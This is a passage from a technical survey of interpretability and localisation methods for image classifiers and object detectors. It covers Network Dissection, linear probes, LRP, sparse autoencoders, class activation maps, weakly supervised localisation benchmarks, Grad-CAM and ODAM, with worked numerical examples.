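To find which part of an image activated a unit, the researchers covered small patches at about 5,000 positions per image and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional stage, the region that affected a unit's activation averaged 72 pixels across, although the network's architecture allows up to 195. Online workers then looked at the 60 image segments that activated each unit most strongly, named their common theme and marked the segments that didn't fit it.

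Many units in that stage responded to objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp. A network with the same layout, trained on photographs of single objects, had fewer units for objects and more for parts of objects. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how well the object distinguishes one scene from another (0.84) than with how often it appears in the images (0.54). So units seem to form for whatever helps with the training task.

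Of the 256 units in that stage, 115 did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these units might represent textures or parts, or that learning was incomplete. The workers also saw only each unit's strongest responses, and Girshick and colleagues' displays had the same limitation.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers with a fixed procedure in *Network Dissection*. They merged several datasets into Broden, in which people had labelled more than 1,000 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts included objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

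For each unit $k$, the method runs all the images through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel at or above the threshold, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. It then compares this mask with the labelled mask $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$, adding up pixels over the dataset:

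$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The method names each unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels, the "dog" labels cover 30,000, and 4,000 pixels are in both. The IoU for "dog" is 4,000/36,000, or 0.11. If the "cat" labels cover 20,000 pixels and share 1,000 with the unit's masks, the IoU for "cat" is 1,000/29,000, or 0.03, so the method names the unit "dog".

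A threshold of 0.04 is very low compared with the 0.5 that a detection usually needs, partly because the masks are so small. A unit's mask covers only 0.5% of all pixels, so if a colour covers 10% of them, even a unit active only on that colour can score no more than about 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change how many units get a name but not how networks rank.

Human raters checked the automatic names for units that people had already been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method sometimes named a different property of the same image region than a person had, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that the person had described as "horizontal lines".

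Polysemanticity makes it questionable whether single units should be named at all. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 original units. The rotation loses no information, because the network could undo it in the next step and compute exactly the same outputs. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts, which suggests that single units, even if imperfect, are much closer to nameable concepts than arbitrary mixtures are.

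The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled, so a unit that responds selectively to something missing from Broden gets a low score. Bau and colleagues also tested classifiers and networks trained without human labels, but not object detection models.

### Parts in a network trained for detection

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari examined the version of AlexNet that Girshick and colleagues had fine-tuned for R-CNN. They looked for 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object, such as a horse's ear or a bicycle's wheel.

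They treated each filter as a part detector. Every local peak in its feature map became a candidate detection, with the activation as its score. A peak's receptive field is far larger than a part such as an ear, so they trained a small regression for each filter and part to predict a tight box from the peak. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the labelled part was at least 0.4. To combine filters, they pooled the filters' detections and used a search algorithm to choose the set with the highest AP.

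| Filters used, last convolutional layer | Mean AP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
| Best single filter, without box regression | 6.1 |
| Best single filter | 19.0 |
| Several filters, chosen by their individual AP | 18.8 |
| Several filters, chosen to work together | 24.2 |
| All 256 filters | 9.2 |

The best combinations had about 19 filters on average. Combining the individually best filters did not help because they often captured the same view of a part, and using all the filters added many false alarms. A part is therefore often spread over several filters that cover its different appearances.

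Even with the best combinations, only 34 of the 105 parts reached 30 AP, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call a generous threshold. They also made the test easy by using training images and looking only inside the labelled objects. The combinations found more than half of the instances for 71 parts, so the main weakness was false alarms. Large parts did better than small ones, with a horse's torso reaching 72.3 AP and its ear only 6.6. Training for detection made little difference, as the same network trained only to classify images scored 23.2.

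Two expert annotators then looked at the ten strongest responses of each filter for each kind of object. On average, 7% of filters consistently responded to a part of that object, 3% to background, and 10% to something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. Most of the rest had no consistent theme. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. By this standard, 59 of the labelled parts had a filter that responded to them, compared with 34 before. Looking only at the strongest responses leaves out most false alarms, which may be why earlier studies that examined a few images reached more optimistic conclusions.

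Finally, they set filters to zero and measured the fall in the score of the correct class. Only about 9 of the 256 filters had a clear individual effect on any given class. Removing those 9 together cut the average score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the others cut it by 28.8. Of the influential filters, 40% responded to a part, compared with 7% of filters in general, and 18% had no theme that the annotators could identify. So the network relies on parts, but a list of its nameable filters would omit some of the most influential ones. They measured only the class score, and different filters could determine the position of the box.

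### Linear probes and concept directions

Since combinations of filters did better than single ones, a concept may be easier to find as a pattern across many channels. A linear probe looks for such a pattern. The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, collects the activations $h$ at positions on wheels and at positions elsewhere, and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart:

$$p(\text{wheel}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

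The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy on new images measures how easily "wheel" can be decoded from the layer. The weights $w$, scaled to length 1, give a concept direction $v$. Rotating the layer, as Bau and colleagues did, would not change what a probe can decode, because the probe's weights can rotate too.

A probe can predict a concept accurately even if the detector's later layers do not use it, because the probe is trained separately. For example, a backbone pre-trained on a large classification dataset may well encode a dog's breed, but a detector with a single class for all dogs might not need that information. The probe can also pick up something that usually appears with the concept instead of the concept itself, such as the road under wheels.

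A more direct test is to add a multiple of the direction to the activations, $h'=h+\alpha v$, and rerun the rest of the detector. The experimenter should follow one candidate detection from before NMS, so that a change in its score or box is not confused with a change in which candidate NMS keeps.

For example, suppose there are two channels and the wheel direction is (0.6, 0.8). The head computes the "car" score as $2h_1-1.5h_2$ and the width offset of the box as $0.1h_1+0.2h_2$. Adding the wheel direction changes the score by 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. It changes the offset by 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.22, which makes the box about 25% wider in a detector that parametrises boxes as Faster R-CNN does. A probe could decode "wheel" perfectly in this detector even though the wheel direction affects only the box and not the label.

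TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018) uses the derivative of a class score along the concept direction instead of taking a full step. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object that TCAV finds only correlations and cannot validate that a concept drives the model's decisions. This criticism is fair for how TCAV finds the direction, but it seems too strong for the derivative, which does depend on how the later layers respond to a change along that direction, though only a very small one.

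Large steps can produce activations unlike any the network had in training. If the detection then disappears, the step may simply have disrupted the layer. Comparing the result with the effect of equally long steps in random directions helps rule this out.

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a study of an image generator, uses probe accuracy only as a heuristic for choosing features. Baker argues that the real test is whether suppressing the features removes the concept from an image and adding them inserts it. Later layers can restore a concept after an edit, so checking that a probe no longer finds it at the edited layer is not enough. Similarly, if an experimenter edits one level of a detector's feature pyramid, the concept may still reach the head through another level.

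Gesina Schwalbe and co-authors use concept directions to decode concepts from a trained object detector's activations, then check its detections against logical rules that relate those concepts. A rule might require every eye to belong to a detected person, so an eye without a person would suggest a missed detection. This monitoring can work even if the detector does not use the concept.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

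Testing features by changing them takes a new run of the network for each one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) estimates the contributions of all features in a single backward pass. It starts with an output score, calls this amount relevance, and distributes it backwards layer by layer. If neuron $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, and the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$, the basic rule is:

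$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

A neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it.

Suppose a "car" score of 4 is the sum of 3 from a wheel channel and 1 from a window channel. These amounts become the relevance of the two channels. Suppose also that the wheel channel's activation of 1.5 is the sum of 2 from a round edge and −0.5 from a patch of grass. The edge then receives a relevance of 2/1.5 × 3 = 4 and the grass receives −0.5/1.5 × 3 = −1, which add up to the wheel channel's relevance of 3.

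The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 2 and −1.9, it would split the same relevance of 3 into 60 and −57. Several variants reduce this problem. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator, LRP-γ gives positive contributions extra weight, and LRP-z⁺ ignores negative contributions, so the edge would receive 3 and the grass 0. These rules give different answers for the same network and image, so an LRP result needs checking against the network's behaviour.

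### Relevance of one channel to one detection

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapts LRP to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and to two segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. For a detector, the method starts from the class score of one box and sets all other outputs to zero. The resulting explanation is specific to one detected object, but it covers the object's label and not the coordinates of its box.

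Their method also separates the evidence by channel. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels. In the car example, it would keep the wheel channel's 3 and drop the window channel's 1, so the heat map would show only the evidence that passed through the wheel channel. They identify what a channel responds to by looking at the images for which it was most relevant, so naming it still depends on human judgement. They treat each channel as one concept, which does not fit polysemantic channels well.

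For a sheep that YOLOv5 detected, an ordinary LRP map highlighted the head and the middle of the body. The two most relevant channels in one layer showed more specifically that bright fur and a front-facing face with ears sticking out mattered in those regions.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the ranking of channels by setting them to zero, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how far the class score fell. They summarised each score curve as an area, which is larger when the score falls faster. They also counted how many channels a person would have to study to cover 80% of the total attribution.

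| Ranking method | Fall in score, YOLOv5 | Fall in score, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv5 | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 2.39 | 1.45 | 35.1% | 22.5% |
| LRP-γ | 2.02 | 1.34 | 41.5% | 17.8% |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1.85 | 1.20 | 53.0% | 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Maximum activation | 1.46 | 0.83 | 68.3% | 44.4% |

All the LRP variants did better than ranking by activation, which makes sense because a channel can be highly active for some other object in the image. But the explanations still include many channels, since 17.8% of a 512-channel layer is about 90 channels.

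### What the channels show about context

Dreyer and colleagues used each channel's heat map, which shows where the channel's evidence lies, to measure how much of that evidence comes from outside the object. Their context score is the share of positive relevance outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. If a channel has 6 units of positive relevance inside the box and 2 outside in one detection, its score for that detection is 0.25.

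As a check, they altered the backgrounds of objects and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The change correlated with the context score at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence that the detections depend on the background, because both measures use LRP relevance.

The same channel could play different roles for different classes. For example, one channel responded to a wave-like texture in bed blankets, bird feathers and the water around boats, so its evidence came from part of the object for birds but from the context for boats.

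The most direct evidence comes from changing the image or the channels. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that channels related to dogs were relevant when YOLOv6 detected frisbees. When they painted over the dog in one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. When they set the dog channels to zero in other images, the raw "frisbee" score fell by about 6% if a dog was present and hardly changed if there was none. The result without dogs suggests that losing these channels does not damage frisbee detection in general. The 6% drop is small, though, and would change the outcome only for a detection already close to the threshold.

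Detecting surfboards depended more on people than detecting people depended on surfboards. This fits the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. In some images, zeroing three of 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. Cao and Johnson used synthetic images, which left open whether a detector needs such context in real photographs. These experiments suggest that it sometimes does.

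### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labelled examples, and single channels may mix several concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Colin and colleagues used to find the features for their study, look for directions without labels. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a much longer list of features $f(x)$, most of which are zero for any given input:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

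ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

The penalty pushes the SAE to represent each activation with a few features, much as in the HOG dictionaries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. If the superposition account is right, these columns should ideally match the directions in which the network represents its concepts.

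Most early research on SAEs was on language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of a convolutional classifier and presented its results as a sign that the approach also works for vision models.

Stevens and colleagues went further and changed the features. They trained SAEs on the second-to-last layer of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, with 24,576 features for CLIP's 768 activations at each image position. To test a feature, they change its value from $f$ to $f'$, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error, so that whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place. The new activation is then:

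$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(f'-f\big)$$

This is the same kind of step as with a concept direction, except that no one had to specify the concept beforehand.

Stevens and colleagues suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph of a blue jay, and a classifier using CLIP's activations changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. They also trained a linear layer to classify each image position from DINOv2's activations, then suppressed a "sand" feature throughout an image. The predictions for sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" or "water", while those for the rest of the image hardly changed.

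Stevens and colleagues also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 represent. CLIP had a feature for accidents that responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest feature in DINOv2 did not respond reliably to the same images. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text, which can connect images that look nothing alike.

Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand and do not report how often suppressing a feature has the expected effect, so it is unclear how typical the blue jay example is. Coherent-looking examples are also weak evidence without an intervention. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies SAEs to an aircraft classifier, cautions that a feature may have no causal influence on the model's output even when the images that activate it most strongly look coherent. Colin and colleagues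 also found that SAE features are not always easy to interpret.

Few or no published studies seem to apply SAEs to complete object detectors. The sand experiment comes closest because its output has a location, but the edited activations passed through only one transformer layer and a linear layer to produce that output. In a detector, an edited backbone feature would still have to pass through the neck and the head, and the experimenter would need to record the box's four coordinates as well as the class score.

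## Localising objects with a model trained only to classify

The scene classifier with units for lamps and buildings was trained without bounding boxes, yet those units were active where the objects were. The network's final, fully connected layers then mixed all positions together, so its output was a scene label with no location. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, replaced those layers with an average over positions and one set of weights per class, so that a class score can be traced back to positions. This produces a class activation map (CAM), a heat map for one class, which can be thresholded to get a box.

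In weakly supervised object localisation, a model learns from images labelled only by class but has to output a box at test time. This is appealing because naming the object in an image takes far less work than drawing a box around it. The task is easier than detection because it assumes that each image shows objects of only one class of interest. Some applications need more than one box per image. *Weakly Supervised Virus Capsid Detection with Image-Level Annotations in Electron Microscopy Images* (2025), for example, describes a method that can find several virus shells in the same image.

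### From a class score to a map

Global average pooling replaces each channel of the last feature map with its average over all positions. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by class-specific weights and adds them up. Let $f_k(x,y)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $w_k^c$ the weight of that channel for class $c$, and $N$ the number of positions. The class score is a sum over channels of a sum over positions, and the order of the two sums can be swapped:

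$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The class activation map $M_c$ gives each position a score for the class, and the average of these scores equals the classifier's score for the whole image.

For example, suppose an image of 200 × 200 pixels shows a dog, with its head at the top left and its body below. The last feature map has 2 × 2 positions and two channels, one for dog faces and one for fur:

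$$f_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad f_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the weights for "dog" are 2 and 0.5, the map is:

$$M=2f_1+0.5f_2=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Its average is 11/4, or 2.75. Pooling first gives channel averages of 1 and 1.5, and 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 is also 2.75.

To get a box, Zhou and colleagues keep the positions above 20% of the map's maximum, take the largest connected region and draw the tightest box around it. Here the maximum is 9, so the cut-off is 1.8. Only the top-left position is above it, and the box covers the top-left quarter of the image. If an annotator's box runs from (10, 10) to (100, 190), the IoU is 8,100/18,100, or 0.45, which is a miss at the usual threshold of 0.5. A cut-off of 10% would also keep the bottom-left position, so the box would cover the left half of the image and the IoU would be 16,200/20,000,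 or 0.81.

Real maps are finer, and Zhou and colleagues got 14 × 14 positions by removing some late layers. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image. These changes usually lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They tested the boxes on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, where a model may make five guesses per image and fails if none of them has both the right class and a good enough box. Their best network, a modified GoogLeNet, failed on 42.9% of the test images. A more elaborate rule for choosing boxes cut this to 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. This comparison favours their method, because AlexNet is older and weaker, and GoogLeNet trained with boxes failed on only 26.7%. Zhou and colleagues had also adopted the more elaborate rule because it improved results on the validation images, which come with boxes.

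### Why the map often covers only the head

The box in the example covers only the dog's head because the face channel contributes most of the score. Zhou and colleagues' maps for "hen" and "briard" (a breed of sheepdog) also highlight the animals' heads. If the head is enough to identify the breed, training does little to make the classifier respond to the rest of the dog.

Average pooling counteracts this a little, since every extra position with some evidence raises the average. With max pooling, only the strongest position affects the result. Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways and got similar classification accuracy, but the localisation error on the validation images was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling.

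Later methods mostly try to hide the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's head, during training. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) blanks out random patches of the training images, so the network sometimes has to recognise a dog from its legs. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels. ACoL trains two classifiers together and erases from one the regions that score highest in the other, while ADL drops the highest-scoring regions within a single network. SPG labels the most active regions of the network's own maps as object and the least active as background, and trains on these provisional labels as well.

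Some tasks need a map that covers only part of the object. *Selective Contrastive Learning for Weakly Supervised Affordance Grounding* (2025), for example, deals with finding the part that matters for an action, which is often small.

In published results, the remedies raised the share of images with both the right class and a good box from 43.6% for CAM to 48.7% on ImageNet. On CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, the share rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

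### How box labels leak into the results

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argued that most of this progress was not real. Someone who tries cut-offs of 20% and 10% on the dog and keeps the one that matches the annotator's box has used the box as a training label, even if the network never saw it. The later methods had more settings, such as how much of the image to hide, and their developers had chosen some of these settings by looking at localisation results, in several cases on the test set.

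Using a fixed cut-off also distorts comparisons between methods. CAM's scores tend to peak sharply on one part of the object, while HaS and ACoL produce more even scores, so a cut-off at 20% of the maximum gives them larger boxes. When Choe and colleagues used the best cut-off for each method, the boxes were about equally good. HaS and ACoL had changed the scale of the scores more than the ranking of positions.

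Choe and colleagues also proved that image labels can be insufficient in principle for localising an object. Suppose a patch showing a duck's head makes the label "duck" 95% likely, a patch of water 60% and a patch showing the duck's feet 40%. Any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so even a perfect estimate of these probabilities would not give the right outline. More photographs of water without ducks would help by lowering the probability for water.

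Their corrected protocol splits each dataset into training images with class labels only, a small separate set with boxes or outlines for choosing settings, and a test set for the final result. Every method gets 30 random trials of its settings. For the main measure, MaxBoxAcc, methods are given the correct class, and the score is how many images get a box with an IoU of at least 0.5, using the cut-off that works best for that method over the whole test set. For OpenImages, which has outlines, the measure is average precision over pixels. The table gives averages over three network architectures, with the later methods shown as differences from CAM.

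| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Blob at the image centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| Trained on the tuning set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

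The best later method gained 0.2 points over CAM. HaS, ACoL and ADL also tended to localise better the less they erased, which is evidence against the idea behind them. The last two rows are baselines. A blob in the middle of every image, with no learning, scores only 11.5 points below CAM, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. A simple network trained on the images set aside for tuning, about five per class on CUB and ten on ImageNet, beats every weakly supervised method. A few boxes therefore seem better used for training than for tuning.

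*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) still uses this protocol, with Choe and colleagues' code and a later version of their measure, which averages over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. But the protocol relies on boxes to choose settings and cut-offs, and Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, measured how much results depend on them. Localisation typically peaks early in training and then gets worse while classification is still improving. When they chose the stopping point and settings by classification accuracy alone, CAM's box accuracy fell from 70.4% to 29.4% on CUB and from 64.1% to 46.8% on ImageNet. The lower CUB figure is about half the centred blob's score.

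Murtaza and colleagues choose settings and cut-offs using automatically generated boxes instead of hand-drawn ones. With boxes derived from CLIP, CAM reached 68.0% on CUB and 63.9% on ImageNet. Rough boxes are therefore good enough for tuning, though they bring in whatever CLIP learned from its much larger training set.

### Self-supervised and text-image models

Since 2020 the larger gains have come from pretrained transformers. DINO and its successor DINOv2, which learn from images alone, tend to produce similar features for patches of the same object. TokenCut treats the patches as nodes in a graph and uses this similarity to cut the graph into object and background, with no training on the target dataset.

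Sabaghi and Oramas (2026), in *TriLite*, add a small trained layer to a frozen DINOv2. At each position, the layer divides a total weight of 1 among three maps: object, background and ambiguous. Training rewards the model if the features averaged over the object map predict the right class. If $p_y$ is the probability of the right class predicted from the background features, the penalty for the background map is:

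$$\mathcal{L}_{bg}=-\log(1-p_y)$$

This is small if the background contains no evidence of the class and grows if parts of the object are assigned to the background. The ambiguous map can include conspicuous things other than the target, such as a person standing next to the target.

CLIP offers another way to localise objects, because its text features can specify what to look for. Comparing the text features of the class name with the features of each patch works badly. In *TeD-Loc*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) found that this gave a box accuracy of 41.1% on ImageNet and 18.8% on CUB, worse than the centred blob. CLIP is trained to match text with whole images, so the features of a single patch need not match the name of what it shows. CLIP-ES gets much better maps from the same model with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based relative of CAM, but it needs the class name first. On CUB,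 using "bird" for every image instead of the correct species raised box accuracy by about 4 points.

TeD-Loc trains patch features to match the text features of the correct class, using CLIP's Grad-CAM maps as provisional labels for object and background. It can localise and classify objects without being given the class. The earlier method GenPromp combines CLIP with an image generator and a separate classifier. In the table, box accuracy takes the correct class as given, while "both right" also requires the model to predict it.

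| Method | Box accuracy, ImageNet | Box accuracy, CUB | Both right, ImageNet | Both right, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.0 | 55.1 | 42.8 | 41.1 |
| TokenCut | 66.8 | 91.1 | 54.4 | 73.4 |
| CLIP-ES | 74.2 | 92.8 | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| GenPromp | 75.0 | 98.0 | 65.2 | 87.0 |
| TeD-Loc | 75.6 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 91.7 |
| TriLite | 77.9 | 98.5 | 65.5 | 87.3 |

Sabaghi and Oramas claim that TriLite has the best results on both datasets, but their comparison omits TeD-Loc, which scores higher on three of the four measures. TriLite is far smaller, with about 23 million parameters to TeD-Loc's 570 million. Much of TriLite's accuracy comes from the pretrained features. On ImageNet, the same added layer reached 71.7% on a transformer pretrained with class labels, 73.2% on DINO and 77.9% on DINOv2. The CAM row uses an older network and scores lower than CAM did under Choe and colleagues' protocol, which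 makes the progress look somewhat greater than it is.

CUB is nearly solved by this measure, though most of its images are close-ups of a single bird. On ImageNet, more than a fifth of TriLite's boxes still miss. TriLite merges several apples into one box, and for classes such as "basketball" and "skis" it sometimes highlights a large area of context instead of the object, like the water around the duck. A precise map can also lower the score. When a branch hides part of a bird, TriLite's map leaves out the branch and splits in two, so a box around the largest piece is too small. Drawing a single box around all the pieces raised box accuracy on CUB by 0.7 points.

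### A good box can come from an unfaithful map

A map that locates objects can be useful even if the classifier didn't rely on them, but to explain the classifier's decision, the map must show what the classifier did rely on. The original CAM is a strong candidate for this because its values add up exactly to the class score. But each position in the last feature map depends on a large patch of the image, so evidence shown on a dog may have come from the grass beside it.

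The score for one class is also only part of a decision between classes. Suppose the map in the worked example is for "briard" and the map for another sheepdog is:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting the other breed's map from the briard map leaves 6 at the head and 0 everywhere else. The body supports both breeds equally, so it has no effect on the choice between them. A map of the head alone would explain this choice better than a map of the whole dog, but it would give a worse bounding box.

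A heatmap can also highlight an object that had no influence on the classifier. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) permanently cut connections inside a classifier so that the bottom 24% of each image could not affect its output. They then tested it on images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the cut-off strip. Most methods in the CAM family, including Grad-CAM, can highlight areas in the strip. These methods give each channel one weight for the entire map, although this network's later layers treat positions differently. A localisation benchmark would still count a box around the hidden object as a success. The original CAM avoids this error because average pooling treats all positions alike.

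Among the remedies for partial maps, hiding patches during training produces a different classifier, so its fuller map does not explain the original one. In TriLite, a separate branch predicts the class, so erasing the map would not change the prediction. TeD-Loc does use its map to weight the patches when it classifies, but it can still locate an object accurately and misclassify it. Without a step that separates the text features of similar classes, its box accuracy on CUB was 97.7%, but it identified the species correctly only 56% of the time.

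*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) makes a similar point about maps refined with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model for outlining objects. The outlines are sharper partly because of what SAM learned about object boundaries, and the classifier may not have used those boundaries.

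## Explaining one detection with gradients

The original CAM needs a network that averages its last feature map and applies one set of weights per class. Detectors instead compute a separate score for each detection, using several further layers applied to part of the feature map. Gradients can still link a detection to the feature map, starting from either the class score of its box or the position of one of the box's sides. Thresholding and NMS don't prevent this because they only select among candidates, and the score and coordinates of a surviving candidate are still ordinary outputs of the network.

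### Why Grad-CAM highlights every person in the picture

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced CAM's class weights with averaged gradients. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $Y$ the output to explain. The weight of each channel and the resulting map are:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

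Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only what raises the score. Without it, the maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question. In a network with CAM's layout, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's class weights up to a constant factor, so the two maps have the same shape. Grad-CAM also works on networks with other layouts, without retraining.

Averaging the gradient over positions does no harm in CAM's layout, where the gradient is the same at every position, but in a detector the gradient varies. Suppose a feature map has two positions and one channel that responds to people, with a person at each position, so the activations are (1, 1). The score of the first detection depends only on the first position, so its gradient is (1, 0). Grad-CAM averages this gradient to 0.5, multiplies both activations by it and gets (0.5, 0.5). The heatmap therefore highlights both people, although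 the second had no effect on the detection. Multiplying gradient and activation position by position gives (1, 0), which correctly highlights only the first person.

The same fault let Grad-CAM highlight objects in the strip that Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau's classifier could not use.

### ODAM

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, multiply position by position. Their method, whose name stands for object detector activation maps, computes a weight for every channel at every position:

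$$w_k=\Phi\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A^k}\right),\qquad H=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\circ A^k\Big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplication position by position, and $\Phi$ is a Gaussian blur. Zhao and Chan blur the gradient because raw gradient maps are noisy, and they adapt the width of the blur to the size of the detected object. The blur has a cost. If it turns the gradient (1, 0) into (0.8, 0.2), the map for the first person becomes (0.8, 0.2), and some heat leaks onto the second. Grad-CAM is the extreme case, with a blur that spreads the gradient evenly over the whole map. (Zhao and Chan also devised a training scheme that reduces leakage between neighbouring objects.)

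The output $Y$ can be the class score or any of the four box coordinates, so each detection gets five maps. FCOS's box outputs are distances to the four sides, so a larger value means a larger box. After the ReLU, the map for the right side therefore shows the features that move that side outwards, and reversing the gradient's sign shows those that move it inwards. Zhao and Chan found that the outward features tended to lie at the object's extremities and the inward ones further inside, while the class score depended mostly on the object's centre.

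A combined map shows a whole detection in one picture by taking the largest of the five values at each position. Because a class score and a distance have different units, the map with the largest numbers can dominate unless the maps are rescaled first. The separate maps are also more informative about why one side of a box is in the wrong place.

### How ODAM scored

Zhao and Chan compared ODAM with Grad-CAM, *Grad-CAM++* (2017) and D-RISE. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the gradients, while D-RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the detections change. They ran FCOS on COCO's validation images and explained only detections whose IoU with an annotated box was above 0.9. Deletion and insertion are on a scale of 0 to 100 here. The last column gives the share of each map's total heat that falls inside the annotated box.

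| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game | Heat inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 92.52 | 36.18 | 26.6% | 20.0% |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9% | 73.1% |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ do badly, as the example of the two people suggests. ODAM is barely better than D-RISE on deletion but clearly better on insertion. The two methods differ most in how concentrated their maps are, with more than four-fifths of D-RISE's heat falling outside the box.

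On CrowdHuman, the hottest point in ODAM's heat map was inside the correct person's box 95.5% of the time, compared with 1.5% for D-RISE. D-RISE relies partly on class probabilities to recognise the original detection in an altered image. Zhao and Chan point out that these probabilities give little information when every object is a person.

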